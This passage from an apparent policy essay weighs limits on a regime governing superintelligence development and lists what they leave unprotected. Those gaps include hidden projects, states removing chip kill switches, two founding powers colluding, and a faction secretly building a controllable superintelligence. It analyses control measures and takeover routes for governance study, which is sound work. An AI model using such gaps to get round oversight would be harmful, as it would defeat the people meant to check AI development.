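If the enforcing states would accept only a few of these limits, the best ones to start with are probably the shared switch, asylum for critics as well as whistleblowers, and a wider vote on who may build superintelligence. These add little to the danger from hold-outs. They would also force a faction to win over more people, and give those who refused to help it somewhere to go. Supervised chips could follow once inspectors had shown that they could quickly detect a seizure of the chips.

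### What would remain unprotected

A hearing cannot undo a mistaken air strike that killed people at a data centre. The limits would also do little about a small hidden project, because nobody would know whom to warn or inspect. If the United States or China openly left the regime and started building, the other members would face a nuclear-armed government that could ignore their panels and votes. They might switch off some of its chips, unless it had already removed the switches.

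The limits are weakest against two founders acting together. Between them they would have most of the world's advanced chips and much of its military power, so they could ignore rules they both found inconvenient. Other states could refuse to help them and people who disagreed could leave, but this would no longer restrain the founders once they had AI systems that made such help unnecessary. If a faction secretly completed a superintelligence it could control, none of the eight limits would be likely to stop it.

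A researcher who could prove the ban mistaken only by running the forbidden experiment would also have no refuge, because the regime exists to prevent that experiment. She could ask the panel to allow a smaller version in a supervised laboratory. If every expert on the panel thought even that too dangerous, she could not lawfully try it anywhere.
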